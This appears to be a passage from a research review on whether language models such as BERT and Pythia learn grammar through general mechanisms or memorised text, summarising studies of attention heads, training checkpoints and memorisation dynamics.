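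This part of German also requires memorisation, because speakers have to learn the gender of most nouns one by one, and a model that applies the rule needs the same information. The memorisation that the study detects is item-specific knowledge about words and contexts, not stored passages. The researchers go further and suggest that if models do not encode such a regular system as rules, they must also memorise more complex grammar. But word order and the structure of relative clauses do not depend on a fixed list of six forms, so models may encode them differently.

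### Mechanisms that several constructions share

If a model uses the same components for constructions that look different, it is treating them as instances of one pattern. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) tested whether the text generators Pythia and Gemma 3 do this. They compared sentence beginnings such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there because "who" is already the object of "liked", whereas the second still needs an object such as "her". Linguists call the link between "who" and the empty object position after "liked" a filler-gap dependency. Such dependencies also occur in other constructions, including direct questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared".

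Like Gidi's team, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time between runs on the two beginnings. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, the same few heads shifted the prediction in all seven constructions tested. A comparison task, completing "Paris is the capital of", depended on other components. The pattern also held for sentences with entirely different vocabulary, which would be surprising if the heads retrieved stored phrases.

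They then multiplied the outputs of three of these heads by up to 1.5. Accuracy on the filler-gap items in BLiMP, the collection of English minimal pairs, rose or stayed level. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also rose, but only in sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, so the heads may help link distant words in general. An improvement from strengthening particular components is better evidence that the model uses them for grammar than a decline from damaging them, since almost any damage can lower a score.

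They found no common mechanism for words such as "any" and "ever", which need a context like negation or a question. Different heads and feed-forward layers mattered in different constructions. Consistent with this, the transformers' performance in Patil's retraining experiments fell most when the training text had no examples of "ever" after "only", as we would expect if a model has to learn these contexts one at a time. A single model can thus have a general mechanism for one part of grammar and more piecemeal knowledge of another.

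Kumon and Yanaka also tried a method that learns a direction in the activations from examples, much as Boguraev's team did to compare languages. The method worked much worse on sentences with new vocabulary, apparently because the learned direction had picked up features of its training sentences. Boguraev's team replaced the verb forms in one test, but their other results would be more convincing if they held for entirely new words.

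Gidi and colleagues found attention heads for verb endings in 29 languages, but it is similarly unclear how far the languages share them. The sharing was strongest when the team measured only the choice between two endings, and weaker when they measured the probability of the right form in general. In languages whose verbs change with the subject, the most important heads directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages whose verbs do not.

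Heads that mattered in two languages also had similar attention profiles in both, with an average similarity of 0.93. However, a high score is easy to reach, because each profile consists of only three numbers, for attention to the pronoun, the verb and everything else, and most of the attention goes to everything else.

Both studies cover text-generating models, and neither tested whether the heads it identified also take part in reciting memorised text. Applying the same copying technique to a recited passage and an agreement sentence in one BERT model would show how much the heads involved in each overlap.

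## The order in which grammar and memorised text appear during training

If a model learns grammar and memorises passages at different times, or if researchers can delay one without delaying the other, the two cannot be the same thing in the weights. Researchers can look for such differences by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Finding that both appear together would prove less, because two separate abilities can depend on something more basic, such as a rough knowledge of which words are common.

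### A sudden change in BERT's attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base on Wikipedia and books with three random seeds and followed each run for 300,000 steps. They looked for attention heads that link grammatically related words. In "birds build ugly nests", for example, one head might attend from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "build". For each type of relation, such as verb and object, they chose the head that most reliably attended to the related word. They measured syntactic attention as the share of words for which the chosen heads attended to the correct related word.

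This share rose abruptly at about the same point in every run, during a steep fall in the loss between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of English minimal pairs, began to climb sharply soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

Each step covered 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, so 20,000 steps covered at most 2.6 billion tokens. By this report's calculation, that is less than one pass over a corpus the size of BERT's. The models had therefore been trained on most sentences no more than once when syntactic attention appeared, so syntactic attention cannot have depended on repeating the same sentences many times. Common phrases would still have occurred many times.

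Chen and colleagues call the interval between the two jumps a "memorization phase", but they mean that the model's activations temporarily varied in more independent directions. They did not test whether the model could restore passages from its training text.

### Suppressing and encouraging syntactic attention

To find out whether the attention pattern matters for grammar, the team changed what they trained the model to do. They added a term to the masked-word loss:

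L = L_masked + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the highest attention weight any head gives to a pair, added up over both directions. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs, and lower loss is better. GLUE is the collection of practical English tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Steps | Masked-word loss | BLiMP (%) | GLUE |
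|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 100,000 | 2.02 | 67 | 69 |
| Encouraged throughout | 100,000 | 2.39 | 74 | 59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 75 | 74 |
| Normal | 300,000 | 1.55 | 75 | 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 300,000 | 1.76 | 62 | 73 |
| Encouraged throughout | 300,000 | 2.17 | 77 | 63 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 76 | 75 |

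Suppression made the models worse at predicting masked words, but this does not seem to fully explain their lower BLiMP scores. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models predicted masked words as well as the normal ones had after 100,000, and were almost level with them on GLUE, but still scored 12 points lower on BLiMP. The exact size of that gap is uncertain, because the standard errors of the two BLiMP scores are 5 and 2 points. The encouraged models had the worst loss but good BLiMP scores. In BERT, being better at predicting masked words therefore does not always mean being better at grammar, as the experiments with shuffled text also suggested.

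The models trained with syntactic attention suppressed seem to have learned to use words from further away. Their loss had its own sudden drop at about 6,000 steps, when they became better at using long stretches of context. Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave a small early advantage that had disappeared by 300,000 steps. When the team kept the penalty on syntactic attention for much longer, that attention no longer jumped, even after they removed the penalty.

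Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs syntactic attention to develop grammatical abilities. This is the best causal evidence on masked models, but the penalty used to suppress this attention may have removed more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, and the penalised models paid less attention to nearby words in general. They would also have had trouble using a memorised pair such as "those horses". Penalising attention to nearby words with no grammatical link would show how much of the damage came from losing syntactic attention. The team acknowledge that their penalty could affect something closely related to the pattern they measured.

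The suppressed models could also be used to study memory. Huang's team found that models recite text largely with their general language abilities, so suppression should make BERT worse at restoring ordinary sentences from its training text. If BERT restored them just as well, that would show that at least part of its memory doesn't depend on syntactic attention.

### The mechanism keeps changing

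The amount of syntactic attention in a fully trained model is a poor guide to its grammatical ability. Across the 25 MultiBERTs, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and BLiMP scores. A model may need only a certain amount of syntactic attention, or need it mainly during training.

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested the fully trained GPT-2 small, in which four attention heads usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend to "window" instead, and checked whether the model now favoured "dusty" over "amused" as the next word. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject and 0 means it treats the window as the subject, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. They suggest that the information may also reach the verb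 by other routes, or that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training. They could not test the second explanation because GPT-2 has no public checkpoints from earlier in training.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows subject-verb agreement through the training of the Pythia language models. Each test pair had a singular and a plural phrase, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and a model had to prefer the right verb after both. The model with 1 billion weights got less than 2% of the pairs right up to step 512, because it always preferred the singular verb. It got 99.0% right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, at step 143,000.

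The parts of the model responsible for subject-verb agreement kept changing after step 2,000. Two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb early on, and a different head did so later. The team also counted how many neurons at the subject's position were needed to account for at least half of the model's preference. This count fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, all of them among the original 42, and then rose to 41 at step 50,000.

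This makes it harder to compare weights across languages. Two models that handle grammar equally well may implement it differently just because one trained for longer, and the thirteen BERT models in the 2023 study came from training runs of different lengths.

### Seen phrases before unseen ones

Some small networks trained for many passes on the same examples show "grokking", meaning they first memorise the examples and only much later solve new ones. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for something similar in ordinary pre-training. They trained language models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps, about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

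They divided BLiMP's minimal pairs by whether a key phrase had appeared in the training text. For the pair "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", the key phrases are "Paula references" and "Paula reference". If either occurred word for word, the pair counted as exposed. The delay is the number of steps between 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and 80% accuracy on the rest:

delay = t(unexposed pairs reach 80%) − t(exposed pairs reach 80%)

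In the model with 60 million weights, the delay occurred for five of six sets of minimal pairs. It ranged from 100 to 900 steps, depending on the set and the random seed, and was 300 to 500 steps for the set with "Paula references". There was no delay for the sixth set, on determiners and nouns, and the team left it out of their main analysis. They had already excluded sets that the models learned too early or never learned well.

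This method does not show that the model memorised anything. The model may be unable to reproduce a phrase that occurs in its training text, and a pair counts as exposed even if only the ungrammatical phrase occurred. Muckatira and colleagues also point out that the unexposed pairs do not test unseen grammar, because other sentences in the training text follow the same rule.

Word frequency could explain the delay. A phrase is more likely to occur in 200 million tokens if its words are common, and a model learns sooner whether a common word is singular or plural. The team compared their results with random splits of the same sizes, which rules out an effect of group size but not of frequency. When Wei's team controlled how often BERT saw each verb, it hardly mattered whether BERT had seen the verb with that subject. Splitting the pairs into groups with equally common words would show whether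 any delay remains.

As in BERT, attention changed while the model's grammar improved. In a few heads, the word being tested began to attend much more to the word that determines its form, as "references" did to "Paula".

### Memorised passages in Pythia

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used a stricter definition, under which a sequence counts as memorised if the finished model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, focusing on the one with 1 billion. They took 32 memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data and 32 that occur up to five times, each set with a control group of the same size.

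Their method splits the change in a sequence's loss at each training step into contributions from the training examples, building on the exact kernel formula that Bell's team derived. The contribution of one example is

−‖Φ‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ, u)

where u is the example's part of the weight update and Φ is the gradient of the loss on the sequence, averaged over the step. An example lowers the loss most if the sequence is sensitive to changes in the weights, the update is large, and the two point in the same direction. The team had to simulate the updates, because Pythia's developers did not save everything needed to reconstruct them.

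Training on a memorised sequence moved the weights in a direction that suited that sequence unusually well, with an average cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised sequences, about 0.25 for rare ones and 0.18 for the controls. Training on other text had little effect on the rare sequences but tended to undo the memorisation of the frequent ones, which may be why those needed so many repetitions.

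The model's loss on the frequent memorised sequences fell below its loss on their controls after 256 steps, and its loss on the rare ones did so after 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in the memorised continuations. Its BLiMP score levelled off between about 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorisation and generalisation emerge in parallel.

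The early dates for the rare sequences are unlikely to reflect verbatim memory. The first 1,000 steps cover about 1% of the training data. By this report's estimate, a sequence with five copies had roughly a 5% chance of having appeared by then, and less than an even chance by step 10,000. The model must therefore have predicted most of these sequences more accurately than the controls before it had seen them, perhaps because they resemble other text. The results on the controls also suggest an explanation other than verbatim memory, since the model correctly predicted more than half as many tokens in them as in the rare sequences. Frequent sequences are different, because one with thousands of copies could have occurred several times in the first 256 steps.

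In the most direct test of whether grammar and memorised text depend on separate weights, the team used checkpoints up to step 2,000 to identify the weights that contributed most to memorisation. Zeroing the 0.02% of the finished model's weights selected this way almost eliminated exact recitation. The loss on the control sequences changed only modestly in the smaller interventions, but the team did not report BLiMP scores after the removal. If the model still handled grammatical agreement, this would be good evidence that exact recitation depends on weights that grammar does not need.

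### From grammar to stored strings in an artificial language

With natural text, it is hard to know how well a model could predict a sentence from general knowledge alone. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing a language. It has 60 words in six classes of ten. Every sentence contains one word from each of the classes A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a word from class U at the beginning or the end. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training data, needs

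log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

to encode a sentence. A model that knows nothing needs 35.44. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for the sentences it trained on, it must have learned which ones they were.

The team trained three tiny text generators on half of the 100,000 possible combinations of A to E. At first, all three improved equally on seen and unseen combinations, approaching 20.93 bits for both. The smallest stayed there. The largest then began to favour the seen combinations and became much worse at the unseen ones, and the middle one did the same to a lesser extent.

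These differences agree with what Morris's team found about capacity. Recording which half of the combinations occurred takes about 100,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the networks could hold roughly 6,000, 100,000 and 700,000 bits, by this reference's estimate.

Wang and colleagues attribute to Morris's team the view that models memorise until they are full and then generalise, and they present their own results as an alternative. But Morris's team mainly compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, while Wang's team followed single training runs. A large model can learn the grammar first and still have room to store individual sentences later.

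In a second artificial language, words of class M always precede words of class N, and words of class P precede words of class Q. The team averaged the token vectors of each class and gave the networks points on the line between the M and P averages, which do not correspond to any word. Early in training, the networks predicted N words after points near the M average and Q words after points near the P average, so they had learned about classes as well as individual words. In the largest network, this pattern later disappeared. It no longer predicted an N word even after the average of the M words, although it usually still did after real M words.

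That stage came after far more repetition than language models normally get. Training made 128 passes over the first language's data and 4,000 over the second's. The original BERT was trained for about forty passes over a far larger and more varied corpus, so it had much less opportunity to memorise everything.

### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

An earlier study also found that BERT learned general patterns before it memorised exceptions. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to mark the names of people, places and organisations, after shuffling up to half of the labels. They describe three phases. BERT first learned the general patterns, and its accuracy on new text rose quickly. It then improved very little for several passes through the data and continued to ignore the wrong labels. Finally, it memorised the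 wrong labels, and its accuracy on new text fell. With 30% of the labels shuffled, stopping in the middle phase lowered validation performance by only 0.9%.

We can infer little from this about the order of learning in pre-training, because BERT had already learned a great deal about English before it was trained on any labels. When Tänzer and colleagues started from random weights instead, the middle phase disappeared and the network learned the wrong labels steadily. Wrong labels also contradict the general pattern, whereas a memorised sentence usually follows the rules of grammar, so a model can get better at grammar and at predicting that sentence at the same time.

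### How far the studies disagree

The three 2026 studies report different orders, but they also measure different things.

| | Small text generators | Pythia | Tiny text generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text, 200 million tokens | Mixed text, about 300 billion tokens | Artificial sentences, many passes |
| Sign of memory | Better grammar scores for phrases that occurred in training | Exact recitation of 32 tokens | Seen sentences more probable than the grammar justifies |
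| Sign of generalisation | 80% accuracy for phrases that did not occur | BLiMP score levels off | Unseen sentences as probable as the grammar justifies |
| Reported order | Seen phrases first, by 100 to 900 steps | About the same time | Grammar first, memory much later |

The results conflict most clearly about the beginning of training. Muckatira and colleagues found that models learned seen items first, while in the artificial language performance on seen and unseen sentences improved together. Word frequency may explain this conflict too. Seen sentences in web text have an advantage because they contain more common words, but seen sentences in the artificial language don't, because all words within a class are equally common.

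The results on later training are easier to reconcile, because how soon a model memorises a sequence depends on how often that sequence has appeared in the training data, and only indirectly on the training step. Some sequences in Pythia's data are repeated so often that the model could memorise them while it was still learning agreement. In the artificial language, each sentence occurs once per pass, so the model can memorise individual sentences only after many passes. A single training run could therefore show both patterns, with heavily repeated passages memorised early and others late or never.

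A more substantial disagreement is whether memorisation damages grammar. It did in the largest of the tiny networks, but Pythia reproduces many passages and still gets about 95% of the agreement pairs right. Spare capacity and heavy repetition of the training data probably explain the damage in the tiny network, though nobody has varied both in a model trained on natural language.

Comparing step numbers across studies cannot establish the order either. Syntactic attention appeared in BERT after about 20,000 steps, whereas the small text generators passed 80% on several agreement tests within 1,000 steps, with batches of similar size. The generators had a much higher learning rate and learned from every token, while BERT learned from only 15% of them. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites evidence that batch size also affects when syntactic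 attention appears. The same attention pattern also occurs in text generators, and *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses it to mark an early change in their training.

Studies therefore need to measure when grammar and memorised text appear within the same training run, and none of the three 2026 studies did this for a masked model. Five of the MultiBERTs have public intermediate checkpoints, but these are too far apart to show the jump in syntactic attention. They could still show whether BERT keeps memorising individual passages during its later passes over the corpus, long after its grammar scores level off.
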